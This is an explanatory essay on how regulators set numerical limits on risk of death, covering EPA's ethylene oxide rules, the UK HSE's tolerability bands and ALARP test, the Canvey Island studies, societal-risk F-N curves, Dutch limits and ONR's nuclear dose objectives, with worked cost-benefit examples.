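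The Clean Air Act allows such an exemption if the technology to meet a standard is not available and national security requires it. Truthdig's *Trump EPA Moves to Repeal Regulation of Cancer-Linked Chemical Ethylene Oxide* reports that seven of the 88 sterilizer plants already met the standards when EPA adopted them. The technology therefore existed, which casts doubt on whether the first condition was met, although this does not prove that the other 81 plants could all install it by the 2026 deadline. Environmental groups have sued over the exemptions.

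In March 2026 EPA proposed to repeal the risk-based part of the sterilizer rule and keep most of the technology-based limits, warning that the rule threatened the supply of sterile equipment. EPA (2026) estimated that the changes would save about $43 million a year, in addition to the lives that would otherwise be lost to unsterilised equipment. The industry sterilises roughly 20 billion devices a year, so the saving is about a fifth of a cent per device. A general shortage caused by cost therefore seems unlikely, though the average is a poor guide to whether a small plant might close. Under the vinyl chloride ruling, EPA could not have used the value of pacemakers and syringes to call a higher cancer risk acceptable, but it could consider that value in the second step.

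EPA's main argument for repeal is that the Act authorises only one residual-risk review for each category of source, within eight years of the technology standard, and that the agency used that review for sterilizers in 2006. The text gives this reading some support, because it sets a deadline for one risk review but requires technology reviews at least every eight years. In 2024, however, the agency reasoned that nothing in the Act forbade a second risk review. Earthjustice's *Comments of Public Health and Environmental Organizations* (2026) calls the proposed repeal unlawful and urges EPA to keep the 2024 rule or strengthen it.

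The new reading conflicts with what EPA said in 2006. Commenters had asked it to account for possible future houses closer to the plants. EPA declined, partly because it could revisit any rule if the evidence justified it. If only one risk review is lawful, EPA cannot conduct another in response to new houses or a thirtyfold increase in estimated potency.

EPA could still tighten limits through a technology review. It did so for ethylene oxide in a 2026 rule on plants that make polyether polyols, which are ingredients of plastic foam, after dropping a second risk review it had proposed. But a technology review has no step in which EPA must ignore cost, and it does not require EPA to bring anyone's risk below 1 in 10,000.

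## The UK bands of unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable risk

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable", but sets no numerical limit on risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) introduced limits for nuclear power stations in 1988, and in 2001 it extended them to the other hazards it regulates. A company that meets these limits can still break the law if it was reasonably practicable to reduce the risk further.

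### A mine road and the test of gross disproportion

The courts had interpreted "reasonably practicable" 25 years before the 1974 Act. *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949) concerned a miner who died when part of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal considered whether the Board could reasonably have secured the road's roof and sides. HSE still bases its guidance to inspectors on two of the judgments. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" was a narrower term than "physically possible". The mine's owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and could leave the risk in place only by showing that the sacrifice was in "gross disproportion" to it. Lord Justice Tucker said that the greater the risk, the less the cost should count.

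Under *Edwards*, an employer may have to pay for a safety measure that costs £2 for every £1 of benefit, which an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject. The employer has the burden of proving that it need not. HSE applies the same test whether a law uses the 1974 Act's phrase or the term ALARP.

The cost includes installing, running and maintaining the equipment, and any production lost during the work. HSE does not consider whether the company can afford it. OSHA must consider what an industry can afford, but does not have to compare the cost of a limit with its benefit.

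Most decisions involve no calculation. An inspector usually compares a company's precautions with established good practice, assuming that whoever set the practice already balanced cost against risk. If good practice requires a guard on a machine's moving parts, the company must fit one, however briefly anyone uses the machine. A habit isn't automatically good practice because a whole industry shares it. An old plant may lawfully remain riskier than a new one, because adding equipment later usually costs more than designing it in, and the old plant has fewer years left to benefit from it.

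### Layfield's request and the word "tolerable"

Sir Frank Layfield led the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station planned for the Suffolk coast. In his 1986 report he recommended that HSE "formulate and publish guidelines on the tolerable levels of individual and social risk" from such stations. He thought public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, and that people had too little information to understand how nuclear safety was regulated. HSE later recalled that many experts had considered risk figures too uncertain and too difficult for the public, and that others had said openly that most people only wanted to believe there was no risk at all.

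A study group of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, had already suggested similar figures in 1983. It put a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 near the limit of what people might accept, and thought hardly anyone would spend their own money to reduce a risk that was already 1 in a million.

HSE answered Layfield with *The tolerability of risk* in February 1988, and revised it in 1992 after public comments and Barnes's Hinkley Point inquiry.

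HSE kept Layfield's word "tolerable" because it describes a different attitude from "acceptable". HSE explained that accepting a risk means being prepared to take it "pretty well as it is". Tolerating a risk means living with it for some benefit, confident that somebody is controlling it properly, while keeping it under review and reducing it further where possible. In 2001 HSE added that society as a whole may tolerate a risk that some people would not willingly take.

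The distinction between tolerable and acceptable risk fits the law, since employers must look for ways to reduce even a tolerable risk. It also lets HSE set a limit without claiming that a plant's neighbours have agreed to it. Someone must still decide whether the benefit is worth the risk. For nuclear power, HSE left that decision to Parliament and the public, and saw its own job as judging whether extra safety was worth the extra cost.

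### How HSE chose the boundaries

| Boundary | Yearly risk of death | HSE's main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of tolerability for workers | 1 in 1,000 | The most dangerous jobs that substantial groups of people do |
| Limit of tolerability for the public | 1 in 10,000 | A tenth of the workers' limit, and about the average risk of dying on the roads |
| Edge of the broadly acceptable, for both | 1 in a million | Everyday hazards such as electricity at home |

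For workers, HSE looked at the most dangerous occupations and judged that a 1 in 1,000 risk of death a year was the most that substantial groups ordinarily accepted in any British industry. Offshore oil workers, miners at the coal face and roofers were among the riskier groups. Only fishermen and small groups such as helicopter pilots, divers and demolition workers faced a higher risk. HSE admitted that gaps in the statistics made these risks hard to estimate precisely. It treated 1 in 1,000 as the line between tolerable and unacceptable risk over any large part of a working life, but allowed exceptional groups to exceed it.

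These statistics are better evidence of the risks people ran than of the risks they accepted. A roofer may not know the odds, or may have no better job to go to. The limit also depends on how dangerous the worst jobs were at the time. If mines and building sites had been safer in the 1980s, the same reasoning would have produced a stricter limit.

HSE reasoned that the limit on the public's risk from any single large plant had to be at least ten times lower than the limit for workers. The resulting limit happened to match the average yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident at the time, and HSE compared it with a 1 in 300 yearly chance of fatal cancer. HSE argued that people who live near a plant do not choose the risk, may share little of the benefit, and expect such risks to be far lower than those they choose for themselves. In 2001 it described the limit as applying to people who bear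 a risk "in the wider interest of society". These reasons justify a lower limit for neighbours than for employees, but HSE gave no calculation for the factor of ten, and the same reasons would support a factor of 5 or 50 equally well.

Barnes had proposed a stricter limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for members of the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for all industries but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations because it was broadly achievable and measurable there.

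HSE justified the lower boundary by how little a one-in-a-million risk adds to the ordinary risks of life. In 2001 it put the average yearly risk of death from all causes at about 1 in 100, which is 10,000 times higher. It also argued that activities with such low risks often prevent more deaths than they cause. Electricity kills about one person in a million each year, but it also provides heat and light and runs life-support machines. This is a good reason to accept the risk from electricity, but the argument is weak for an equally risky activity that has no such benefits.

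Background risk also varies widely with age. According to HSE's figures for 1999, girls aged 5 to 14 had a yearly risk of death of 115 in a million, and men aged 65 to 74 had a risk of 27,777 in a million. An extra one in a million a year, the lower boundary, would have raised a girl's risk by less than 1%. An extra 100 in a million, the upper limit for the public, would have nearly doubled her risk but raised a man's by less than 0.4%. The comparison with background risk therefore supports the lower boundary at every age, but for children it gives little support to the upper limit.

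### Extending the bands beyond nuclear power

HSE consulted on a general version of the scheme in 1999, received more than 150 responses and published *Reducing risks, protecting people* in 2001. HSE explained there that regulators tend to use some combination of three tests:

- **Equity:** everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, so nobody may face more than a fixed maximum risk.
- **Utility:** the benefit of a safety measure must bear some stated relation to its cost.
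- **Technology:** everyone must use the best controls available.

HSE thought each test worked badly alone. A fixed maximum often leads regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases. Comparing costs with benefits puts no upper limit on the risk to one person. Requiring the best technology could force a furniture maker to keep its workshop as clean as a medicine factory. The three bands combine the tests by setting a fixed limit at the top, comparing costs with benefits in the middle and lower bands, and applying good practice throughout. EPA's two steps for air pollutants similarly combine a health limit with a later look at cost.

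HSE offered its figures only for risks of death. Its exposure limits for workplace chemicals do not correspond to these figures, because scientists can rarely convert a concentration in the air into a probability of harm. HSE allows exceptions even for risks of death, and firefighters may briefly run a risk in the unacceptable band while they are saving lives.

Regulators may also act on risks below one in a million. Between 1994 and 1999 the yearly risk of death from using gas averaged about 1 in 1.5 million across Great Britain. HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords avoided the cost of simple safety checks and put their tenants at greater risk. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for commercial adventure activities, even though deaths had been rare.

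HSE attributed both decisions to "societal concerns", its term for public reactions that go beyond the size of the risk to any one person. The gas decision did not need that explanation, because a tenant with a faulty boiler faces a far higher risk than the national average, and HSE would have identified this with its usual method of assessing the most exposed person. The canoeing case is a clearer example of public concern leading to stricter rules than the figures alone would justify.

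At the unacceptable end of the scale, outright bans are rare. HSE's examples include 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that turns readily from a solid into a vapour, and certain pottery glazes that had poisoned workers with lead. HSE justified both bans by arguing that exposure was very hard to control and that manufacturers could use safer alternatives, not by calculating that the risk exceeded 1 in 1,000.

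### Accident rates far below the limits

In 2001 HSE wrote that its limits "rarely bite", because it had set them with the hardest activities to control in mind and most industries did much better. HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026) reports that 126 workers died in accidents in the year to March 2026, compared with 495 in 1981. The latest rate, which is provisional, is 0.37 deaths per 100,000 workers, or about 1 in 270,000. This is about 270 times lower than the limit for workers.

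HSE compares each industry's rate with the five-year average for all industries. The table converts these comparisons into approximate yearly risks, using an assumed average of 0.39 deaths per 100,000, based on about 130 deaths a year over the period.

| Industry | Rate compared with the average | Approximate yearly risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture, forestry and fishing | 21 times | 1 in 12,000 |
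| Waste and recycling | 10 times | 1 in 26,000 |
| Construction | about 5 times | 1 in 50,000 |
| Manufacturing, transport and storage, administration and support | 1.5 to 2.5 times | 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Retail, motor repair, hotels and restaurants | about half | 1 in 500,000 |

Even agriculture's death rate is about a twelfth of the limit, but it has hardly improved since 1999/2000, when it was about 1 in 13,000, excluding sea fishing. Construction's rate that year was 1 in 21,000, more than twice what it is now. The comparison is rough because the older figures cover a single year.

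Some workers face a higher risk than these averages. The self-employed die in accidents at about three times the rate of employees, and workers aged 65 and over at four times the rate for all ages. The statistics also exclude workers who die while travelling by sea or air, so they largely omit fishermen and helicopter pilots, two of the groups whose risk HSE once placed above 1 in 1,000.

Disease is a much larger omission. HSE estimates that past exposure at work, mainly to chemicals and dust, causes around 13,000 deaths a year from lung disease and cancer, about 100 times the number from accidents. Spread over today's workforce of about 34 million, that would be a yearly risk of roughly 1 in 2,600. This is not the risk to present workers, because many of those who died had retired, and their exposure often occurred decades ago. But if the average risk in earlier decades was near that level,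 the most heavily exposed workers probably faced risks above 1 in 1,000. The gap between the limit and current practice is therefore well established only for accidents.

A limit so far above normal practice is dangerous if companies misread it as a target or a pass mark. A building firm whose workers faced a yearly risk of death of 1 in 2,000 would be within the limit, even though that is 25 times the construction average. HSE warned against this misreading in the 1992 edition, which said employers had a legal duty to do better than the level "regarded as just tolerable". In 2001 it said that its procedures should in practice bring risks into the broadly acceptable band or close to it.

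### An ALARP decision with numbers

For a company already within the limits, the main question is whether a further measure is reasonably practicable. Answering it with figures requires a monetary value for preventing a death. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* uses £1,336,800 at 2003 prices, and twice that for a death from cancer.

The value of preventing a death is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay £10 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £1 million to prevent one expected death. HSE took its value from the Department of Transport, which had originally proposed £500,000 at 1987 prices. According to HSE, the department chose a figure at the very bottom of the range that studies suggested because it did not want to depart too far from its previous value. The gross disproportion requirement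 may partly make up for this low starting point.

Suppose 50 people work in a chemical plant that will run for another 20 years, and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of dying from a toxic leak. The company could install leak detectors or a more expensive set of automatic shut-off valves.

| | Leak detectors | Shut-off valves |
|---|---|---|
| Each worker's yearly risk afterwards | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
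| Reduction in yearly risk | 10 in 100,000 | 18 in 100,000 |
| Expected deaths prevented over 20 years | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Value of the benefit | £134,000 | £241,000 |
| Cost | £200,000 | £900,000 |
| Cost divided by benefit | 1.5 | 3.7 |

The calculation for the valves is:

- 50 workers × 18 in 100,000 × 20 years = 0.18 deaths prevented
- 0.18 × £1,336,800 = about £241,000
- £900,000 ÷ £241,000 = 3.7

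Both measures cost more than their benefits are worth, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject them. Under ALARP, the company compares each measure's ratio of cost to benefit with a disproportion factor, the highest ratio it must accept. The courts have never set this factor. HSE has no formula for it but believes it should rise with the risk. After a review of nuclear regulation, the government plans to define gross disproportion in legislation.

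With a factor of 5, the company could not refuse either measure on grounds of cost. HSE expects a company in this position to choose the option that leaves the lowest risk, so it would have to install the valves. It would have to do so even though the detectors would provide more than half the benefit for less than a quarter of the cost, and even though the risk was already only a fifth of the limit for workers.

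HSE measures each option against the present situation, so a modest improvement can weaken the case for a larger one later. If the company had installed the detectors a year earlier, the valves would now prevent only about 0.08 more deaths, a benefit valued at £107,000. The valves would cost 8.4 times that amount, which is above the factor of 5.

HSE might still reject the company's argument. It warns that some inputs to these calculations may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and it does not find a result compelling if the ratio exceeds the disproportion factor by less than that uncertainty. The company's ratio of 8.4 is only 1.7 times the disproportion factor, so it would have to show that it had used cautious figures. If shut-off valves were already good practice at similar plants, the company would have to install them or prove that an alternative was at least as effective.

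The test limits how much a company must spend. With a factor of 10 and the doubled value for cancer, the limit is about £27 million for each death prevented. The controls that EPA rejected in its benzene rule would have cost at least $100 million for each cancer prevented, so a British regulator would probably have rejected them too.

The same method can require very little spending on a rare disaster. In HSE's example, an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 340, 40 of them permanently. Its probability is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will last 25 years. HSE values eliminating this risk at £9,283. It considers it unlikely that a company would have to spend more than 10 times the benefit, so this company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000.

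The amount is small because the explosion has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of happening during the plant's life. If it did happen, the same method would value the deaths alone at about £27 million. Before the company applies the disproportion factor, the calculation also treats 20 deaths in one explosion the same as 20 deaths in separate accidents. HSE believes that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one person each, and that judgements about gross disproportion should reflect this. It has a separate limit on the likelihood of a major industrial site having an accident that kills 50 or more people.

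## Canvey Island and limits on accidents that kill many people

A limit on individual risk doesn't depend on how many people would die together. In 1992 HSE gave the example of a supermarket near a chemical site, where a resident would face a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. A customer who shops there for an hour a week faces 1/168 of that risk, or about 1 in 17 million, well within the broadly acceptable band. But the shop is full of people all day, and one accident could kill hundreds of them. HSE therefore judged such buildings by how many people they held. In its planning advice, a shop with 300 customers at its busiest counted as 30 houses.

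A new housing estate beside a chemical works raises the same problem. It does not change the risk to anyone already living there, but it adds to the number of people a single accident would kill. HSE assessed more than 5,000 such proposals in 15 years. It thought each would add very little to the national risk, but that together they would add a significant amount if uncontrolled. Britain's limit on this kind of risk, called societal risk, goes back to a study of Canvey Island in the Thames estuary.

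### The 1978 study

United Refineries received planning permission for an oil refinery on Canvey in 1973. Canvey's MP, Sir Bernard Braine, told Parliament that the island already had gas, oil and chemical stores and about 33,000 residents (Hansard, 1978). At a 1975 inquiry into whether to revoke the permission, an assessor recommended studying the area's hazards together. HSE gave the work to safety analysts at the UK Atomic Energy Authority and published the results in June 1978. The employment secretary called the study the first of its kind in Britain and probably in the world (Hansard, 1978).

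The complex included a natural gas terminal, several refineries, a plant that filled gas bottles, a chemical store and a fertiliser factory, according to *The Approach of a Regulatory Authority to the Concept of Risk* by Dunster, then HSE's deputy director general. The analysts estimated how often large amounts of ammonia, hydrofluoric acid, liquefied gas or flammable liquid would escape, and how many people each release would kill. They aimed for realistic figures, but Dunster thought the results were somewhat pessimistic, though probably by no more than a factor of ten in either the probabilities or the casualties.

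| | Before improvements | After improvements |
|---|---|---|
| One person's yearly risk of death, existing plants | 530 in a million | 130 in a million |
| The same, with the proposed refineries | 920 in a million | 140 in a million |
| Yearly chance of an accident killing more than 1,500, existing plants | 1 in 590 | 1 in 3,300 |
| The same, with the proposed refineries | 1 in 340 | 1 in 2,500 |

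If every islander had faced the initial risk from the existing plants, the average toll would have been about 17 deaths a year. In most years nobody would have died, because much of that average came from rare disasters. Even the reduced risk was slightly above 1 in 10,000 a year, the limit HSE later set for members of the public, although that limit covers a single plant and Canvey had several.

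HSE concluded that the initial risks had to be reduced, but that no plant needed to close if its owners made the recommended improvements. The government accepted this in 1979, and Hansard's *Canvey Island and Thurrock* (1979) lists what had changed by then. British Gas had emptied a liquefied petroleum gas pipeline and was cutting its stock of the gas from over 12,000 tons to about 3,000. One of the two ships that delivered liquefied natural gas had extra deck protection. The port authority had imposed an eight-knot speed limit, and the fertiliser company was checking its ammonia for impurities that could damage the storage tank. HSE also advised against new housing developments within about a kilometre of each hazardous site. The council still planned to allow individual houses there, because HSE had not called for existing homes to be removed.

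Braine told the Commons that the risk would remain unacceptable even after all the improvements, and that a third of it came from British Gas's methane terminal (Hansard, 1980). The inspector at the reopened refinery inquiry largely agreed with HSE about the size of the risks. But he worried about what an accident at the terminal might do, so he judged it wrong to leave the terminal so close to homes unless a foolproof device could protect the public. In March 1981 the environment secretary, Michael Heseltine, announced a full inquiry into whether the terminal should stay (Hansard, 1981).

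### From Canvey to the limit of 50 deaths

HSE had no numerical limit when it judged Canvey. Dunster wrote that HSE decided mostly case by case. HSE's advisers later derived the limit from the risk that remained on the island after the improvements.

HSE's second Canvey report, published in 1981, revised the method and estimated somewhat lower risks, according to *Lees' Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*. HSE later estimated that, after improvements, the chance of an accident causing 1,500 or more deaths or serious injuries was 1 in 5,000 a year. For comparison, it estimated that the chance of an aircraft accident killing 500 people in Britain was 1 in 1,000 a year.

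In 1991 an official committee studying the transport of dangerous chemicals used the second Canvey report to set a limit on the risk from ports to a local community. It judged a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of an accident killing 500 people to be just tolerable. In 2001 HSE kept the frequency but lowered the number of deaths, making an accident that killed 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency was more than 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE also traced its criterion to Canvey, but did not explain why 500 had become 50.

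HSE also narrowed what the limit covered. The 1991 figure was for the total risk to a community, while the 2001 figure is for a "single major industrial activity", such as a pipeline, a railway line or all the plant that one company controls at one location. If five companies on one estate each had a 1 in 5,000 chance of killing 50 people, their neighbours would face a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an accident. The new limit is therefore less strict for places like Canvey than the change from 500 deaths to 50 suggests.

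HSE justified the limit by saying that ministers had judged the reduced risk at Canvey just tolerable. This is weak support for a national limit, because ministers had accepted HSE's advice about particular plants that already existed, and two years later a minister in the next government announced an inquiry into whether the source of a third of the risk should remain. HSE wrote that the criterion applied directly only to major industrial installations and might not suit burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums.

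The limit has also had less force than the limits on individual risk. HSE's now-withdrawn guidance for inspectors of major-hazard sites called the top band of individual risk "intolerable" but the top band of societal risk only "uncomfortably high". Under this guidance, HSE did not enforce reductions in purely societal risk. Companies were to take cheap measures voluntarily and make larger changes when old plant wore out.

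HSE's estimates from 2001 to 2004 suggested that about 55 sites needed new policies for on-site safety or nearby development (*Societal risk seminar*, 2009). HSE consulted on such policies in 2007. Its summary of the responses, *Proposals for revised policies to address societal risk*, reports that 97% of the 76 respondents who answered the question wanted regulators to consider societal risk when controlling hazardous sites. Some respondents, mainly from industry, worried that the calculations were too imprecise.

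### How a frequency-number curve works

Analysts plot societal risk on a frequency-number (F-N) curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Both axes usually have logarithmic scales, so each step multiplies the value by ten. The curve never rises from left to right, because every accident that kills at least 100 people also kills at least 10.

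To turn this into a limit, a regulator picks an anchor point and draws a straight line through it. A slope of minus one means that if the number of deaths is ten times higher, the permitted frequency is ten times lower. With a slope of minus two, it is a hundred times lower. For a line through the British point, with a slope of minus a:

permitted frequency = 1/5,000 × (50/N)ᵃ

For accidents that kill 500 or more people, this gives:

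- slope of minus one: 1/5,000 × 50/500 = 1 in 50,000 a year
- slope of minus two: 1/5,000 × (50/500)² = 1 in 500,000 a year

HSE's guidance for inspectors assumed a line with a slope of minus one, as the 1991 committee had. The committee's limit on the frequency of accidents killing 50 or more people was ten times HSE's 2001 limit.

Suppose a site could have three kinds of accident: a fire that kills 5 people, with a yearly frequency of 1 in 1,000; an explosion that kills 60, at 1 in 10,000; and a toxic cloud that kills 600, at 1 in 100,000. Adding the frequencies from the deadliest accident down gives the site's curve to compare with the two lines.

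| Deaths | Frequency of that many deaths or more | Limit with slope of minus one | Limit with slope of minus two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 900 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50 |
| 60 | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 7,200 |
| 600 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 720,000 |

The site meets the first limit at every point. It fails the second because the toxic cloud is about seven times as likely as that limit allows. The two lines cross at 50 deaths, so the steeper one is more lenient below that number.

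The slope also determines how many expected deaths the limit allows from accidents of different sizes. If a site's curve matched a limit line with a slope of minus one, accidents killing between 50 and 500 people would cause about 0.023 deaths a year on average, and so would accidents killing between 500 and 5,000. With a slope of minus two, the smaller accidents would cause 0.018 deaths a year and the larger ones 0.0018. HSE accordingly described a slope of minus one as making no specific adjustment for aversion to large accidents.

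### The Dutch limits

The Netherlands chose the steeper slope and much lower numbers. A Dutch decree of 2004, issued after a fireworks warehouse exploded in Enschede in 2000, limited the risk of death at homes near hazardous sites to one in a million a year. This is a hundredth of the British limit for members of the public, and the improved risk at Canvey would have been 130 times the Dutch limit. The two countries were closer on new housing. In 2001 HSE generally advised against significant housing developments where the yearly risk of death was above 10 in a million, and did not object on safety grounds where it was below 1 in a million.

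The decree gave a guide value for group risk, the Dutch term for the risk of accidents that kill several people at once. The value was 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents killing 10 or more people and 1 in 10 million a year for those killing 100 or more, so the permitted frequency fell with the square of the number killed.

| Deaths or more | British point, slope of minus one | Dutch guide value |
|---|---|---|
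| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 500 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 250 million |

The Dutch figure is 500 times lower than the British one at 50 deaths and 5,000 times lower at 500. These ratios exaggerate the difference in protection, because a Dutch authority could approve a development above the guide value if it justified the decision. The British figure is the upper limit of what HSE considered tolerable, and companies below it must still do whatever is reasonably practicable to reduce the risk.

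The Dutch Environment and Planning Act, in force since January 2024, kept the one-in-a-million ceiling for homes. It deals with group risk mainly through "attention areas", zones around a site where a fire, an explosion or toxic gas could endanger people even indoors.

### Whether one large accident is worse than many small ones

A slope of minus two treats one accident that kills ten people as worse than ten accidents that kill one person each. Critics object that ten people die either way, and each loses just as much. Giving extra weight to large accidents can also lead to more deaths when money is short. Suppose two safety measures cost the same. One would prevent ten separate deaths over the life of a plant, and the other would remove a 1% chance of an accident killing 500 people, which prevents five deaths on average. A regulator that multiplied each accident's probability by the square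 of the number killed, in line with a slope of minus two, would score the first measure at 10 and the second at 2,500. It would choose the second, and five more people would die on average.

Defenders of extra weight reply that a disaster does harm that a death count leaves out. An accident killing 1,500 people on Canvey would have killed about one islander in 22. Schools, surgeries and fire crews would have lost staff when survivors most needed them, whereas the same number of deaths spread across the country over several years would have left every town's services running. A disaster can also damage institutions. HSE's guidance for inspectors lists public outcry, political reaction and loss of confidence in the regulator among society's reactions to an accident. People who no longer trust a regulator may ignore its warnings or oppose plants that are safe.

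The damage to communities is a good reason to give large accidents some extra weight, but it does not justify squaring the number of deaths. The damage depends on the size of the place as well as the size of the accident, since 1,500 deaths would harm an island of 33,000 people far more than a city of several million. A regulator could estimate this damage directly and add it to the deaths.

Public outcry is a weaker reason, because people may fear one hazard more than another that kills just as many. Dunster saw this in nuclear safety, where HSE worked to prevent accidents even when the risk was much lower than in most other industries. He thought the policy followed a widely shared sense of what was proper, which made it "expedient but not necessarily right".

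British practice has been inconsistent. HSE's guidance told inspectors to judge societal risk by the expected number of deaths, because research had cast doubt on formulas that give extra weight to large accidents. But according to HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, aversion to disasters should still count in judgements about gross disproportion. This aversion therefore affects how much a company must spend, but HSE doesn't state by how much.

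In *Recommendations on land use*, the board that investigated the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot noted this gap. It found no clear basis in law for giving extra weight to accidents that kill many people, and urged HSE to agree a weighting with planners, site operators and other experts. The 2007 consultation had left the same question open. Without an agreed weighting, two inspectors could reasonably disagree about how much a company must spend to prevent the same explosion.

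## Nuclear power and the conversion of a risk of death into a radiation dose

The operator of a nuclear site can measure or calculate the radiation dose a neighbour receives, but it cannot measure whether the site adds one in a million to the neighbour's yearly risk of death. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which began as a division of HSE and now licenses Britain's nuclear sites, therefore states several of its limits as doses. For people outside a site, HSE's lower boundary became 0.02 millisieverts (mSv) a year. In 2025 a review for the government called this figure too strict, and in July 2026 ONR proposed to raise it fivefold.

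### From one in a million to 0.02 millisieverts

The conversion combines HSE's boundary of one in a million a year with the linear no-threshold model. On that model, each sievert (1,000 mSv) adds 5% to a person's risk of dying of cancer. Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the report of a taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton, sets out the derivation:

0.000001 a year ÷ 0.05 per sievert = 0.00002 sieverts a year = 0.02 mSv a year

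Multiplying instead of dividing gives the calculated risk from any other dose. The table does this for doses that Fingleton lists.

| Dose | Source or limit | Risk of fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 mSv | ONR's yearly objective for people off the site | 1 in a million |
| 0.08 mSv | One transatlantic flight | 4 in a million |
| 1 mSv | Legal yearly limit for the public | 5 in 100,000 |
| 2.7 mSv | Average yearly dose in the UK | 1.35 in 10,000 |
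| 8.3 mSv | Average yearly dose in Cornwall | about 4 in 10,000 |
| 20 mSv | Legal yearly limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 |

The legal limits follow international recommendations, but they fit HSE's bands fairly well. The limit for workers corresponds exactly to HSE's ceiling of 1 in 1,000 a year, and the limit for the public corresponds to half of HSE's ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year.

The average person's dose carries a calculated risk above HSE's ceiling for the public, but that ceiling applies to the risk that a single plant adds. Almost all of the average dose comes from natural sources, such as radon gas, and from medical procedures that benefit the patient. A dose of 0.02 mSv is small by comparison. An average person in Britain receives that much about every three days, and someone in Cornwall receives it in less than a day.

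HSE and ONR have also used one in a million as the highest added yearly risk of death at which land can leave nuclear licensing, according to a document from the International Radiation Protection Association (IRPA).

### Safety levels and safety objectives

ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014) guides inspectors who judge whether a plant is safe enough. It has nine numerical targets, most with two values. The "basic safety level" marks the edge of the unacceptable band, and the "basic safety objective" the edge of the broadly acceptable one. For people off the site, the level is a dose of 1 mSv a year and the objective is 0.02 mSv a year.

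ONR expects every new plant to meet the safety levels, two of which are legal dose limits that no operator may exceed. An old plant that fails one of the other levels may keep running only if its operator can show that no improvement is reasonably practicable in the short term, and has a plan to reduce the risk as soon as it can. Otherwise ONR considers shutting the plant down.

Once a plant meets an objective, ONR considers its inspectors' time better spent elsewhere. The operator still has a legal duty to reduce the risk further if that is reasonably practicable. It may be entitled to stop before reaching the objective if going further would cost too much. According to Fingleton, the usual practice is to require safety measures costing up to ten times their benefit when a plant is at the safety level, and no more than their benefit when it is at the objective.

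The dose objective for neighbours comes from HSE's risk figures and the linear model, but the objectives for workers do not, although Fingleton writes that they do. The objective for employees who work with radiation is 1 mSv a year, which the model converts to a risk of 50 in a million. For other employees it is 0.1 mSv, or 5 in a million. Both risks are above HSE's lower boundary of one in a million.

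For accidents, ONR limits how often a dose may occur as well as how large it is. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft of the next edition, gives these yearly frequencies for all the accidents at one facility that could expose a person off the site:

| Dose to a person off the site | Upper boundary | Lower boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 mSv | 1 | 1 in 100 |
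| 1 to 10 mSv | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 to 100 mSv | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 to 1,000 mSv | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| over 1,000 mSv | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |

Each tenfold increase in dose cuts the permitted frequency to a tenth. In each of the first four ranges, the highest dose multiplied by the upper frequency is 1 mSv a year, the same as the legal limit for routine exposure.

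ONR also limits the yearly chance of an accident that would eventually kill 100 or more people. The upper boundary is 1 in 100,000 and the lower is 1 in 10 million. HSE's general limit for major industrial sites is 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths. If the allowed chance halves when the number of deaths doubles (a slope of minus one), the limit for 100 deaths would be 1 in 10,000. ONR's upper boundary is ten times stricter, and it includes deaths from cancer many years after the accident and far from the site.

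### How inspectors' guidance became a design target

Designers came to aim for objectives that were meant to help inspectors decide when to stop. ONR described its objectives as reflecting "modern standards and expectations", so a company seeking approval could reasonably conclude that it should meet them. Adding equipment often seemed easier than persuading an inspector that it was unnecessary. Fingleton reports that new companies in the British market also feared that arguing with the regulator would damage their reputation.

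He describes the same process with established good practice. When one plant adopts a stricter precaution, inspectors and designers may treat it as the standard for the next. During ONR's assessment of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a Hitachi-GE design, some inspectors objected to the height at which it handled spent fuel. They cited a 30-centimetre lifting limit at Sizewell B, a different kind of reactor. One alternative would have required a ramp structure 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after the argument had taken considerable time and money.

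Hitachi-GE also added high-efficiency filters to the ventilation of its fuel-handling and waste areas. Fingleton puts the benefit at one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If he means the limit for the public, the filters saved a neighbour 0.0001 mSv a year. Suppose 10,000 people had received the full benefit for 60 years:

10,000 people × 0.0001 mSv × 0.00005 per mSv × 60 years = 0.003 deaths prevented

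HSE values preventing a death from cancer at about £2.7 million, so that is worth about £8,000. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, ALARP would justify spending only £80,000. Fingleton calls the filters expensive but does not give their price.

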